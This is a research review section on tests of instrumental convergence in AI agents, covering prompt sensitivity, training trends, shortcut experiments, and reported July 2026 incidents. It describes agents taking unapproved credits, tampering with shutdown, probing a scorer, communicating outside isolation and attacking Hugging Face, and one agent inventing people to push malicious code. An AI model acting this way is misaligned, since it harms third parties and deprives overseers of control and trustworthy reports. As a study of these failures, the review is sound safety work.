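A separate question is whether language models pursue survival, resources or freedom from oversight across many assigned goals. Researchers first tested this by asking models what they would do. The best-known test, InstrumentalEval, comes from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues. The test's 76 scenarios cover evading shutdown, breaking into computers, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning of this kind.

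The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model gives instrumental answers. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time when told to put uninterrupted completion of the task first, and 2.8% of the time when told to be open and obey human overrides. The rate for the version not trained to follow instructions changed much less, from 60% to 25%. We can therefore learn little about a model from its rate on this test unless we also know the prompt.

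If task rewards teach models to pursue instrumental goals, models should pursue them more often as training proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 published versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. The rate of instrumental goal pursuit was 25.0% before any reward-based training. It rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between pairs of answers and peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. In early results for a larger model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last.

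The peak is less certain than the fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The drop is also smaller in the judge's average score than in the percentages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.30 to 0.22 between the first stage and the last. The test measures what a model writes about imaginary situations, and the model was rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers, where survival or resources would help little. The result is evidence against the idea that any training on task rewards makes a model steadily more power-seeking, but it doesn't show what training on long tasks with tools would do.

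### Shortcuts with real tools

Tests in which models can act have produced lower rates. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) made seven advanced models administrators of a realistic Linux system and ran 2,800 tasks. Estimates of power-seeking, corrected against human judgements, ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The test detected every case when prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, so it could find the behaviour. Models gamed the wording of their task or resisted a change of goal more often than they sought power.

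Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, looked for the cause by changing one condition at a time. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved using a more privileged account or tampering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

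| Change to the task | Compared with | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | Ordinary version | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Ordinary version | +6.2 |
| Rule about the shortcut vague | Ordinary version | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Ordinary version | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added | Critical version | −0.5 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

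The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters, since the rules are the same in both versions and only the benefit differs. The first row covers cases where the honest way fails. In one, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Human reviewers, with help from a model, linked 83 of the 86 cases to the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first.

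Shortcut-taking was concentrated in a few tasks and models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases, and two Gemini models accounted for 66%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 attempts each, though that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The reported effects imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from versions that permitted the shortcut, so those cases broke no rule.

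Small changes to the instructions had large effects here as well. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 in 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem. Unclear instructions may also explain some earlier results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 report of agents resisting shutdown, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed to conflicting instructions. An agent ordered both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to disobey one of the orders, so finishing the task doesn't prove that it values its survival.

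### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents crossed limits outside the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents took action against real people and organisations on the open internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
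|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs, or 92%. The 19 actions weren't independent. Most belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things an earlier agent had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

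AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. They explored the system they were in without attacking it. They crossed a limit on whom they were allowed to act against, but AISI had never told them about it. On the day AISI published its findings, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second tester had disclosed further cases.

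In the larger incident, earlier that month, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could exploit weaknesses in software. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

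METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had an impossible task. They had found a way to produce the code that would count as success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the information seemed valuable only because the agents were mistaken about the scorer.

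"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of the agents joined the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. We can't conclude that the other agents did nothing wrong, because METR examined only agents that had used the board. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, highlights one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused.

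### Competing explanations

AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. This helps explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but the filters were also off in the 112 uneventful runs. Missing instructions may be a better explanation. AISI had not forbidden the agents to deceive people because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling, and the Gemini follow-up suggests that a reminder can help. However, the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, so ignorance of the rules can't fully explain their behaviour.

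Both incidents involved impossible tasks. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. The controlled experiment is consistent with this pattern, since blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect on the use of shortcuts. The pattern may also explain why agents in AppWorld ignored a solution in plain sight while other agents attacked a company for clues about a scorer, since an agent with a workable route has little reason to pursue unexpected discoveries. AISI notes, though, that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

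In most of the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have sought information as a means to task success. They looked for something specific that they expected to raise their scores. Activity around Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, although many runs also ended at about that time. Agents interested in the systems for their own sake would still have had plenty to explore.

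The usefulness explanation does not easily explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Training may plausibly have produced that inclination, along with the persistence that AISI describes, but nobody has shown this. How the behaviour arose in training was outside METR's remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such conduct, an investigation that could take weeks or months.

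Neither investigation shows that an intrinsic reward was involved. The word "curiosity" can mislead here, because some safety researchers use it for going beyond set limits. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and counts it among the misaligned motives. An agent that breaks into a server only to improve its task score could look curious on a test based on that definition. To distinguish curiosity from score-seeking, an experimenter could give agents a solvable task with a guaranteed reward for completing it, then record whether they still went looking for the scorer.
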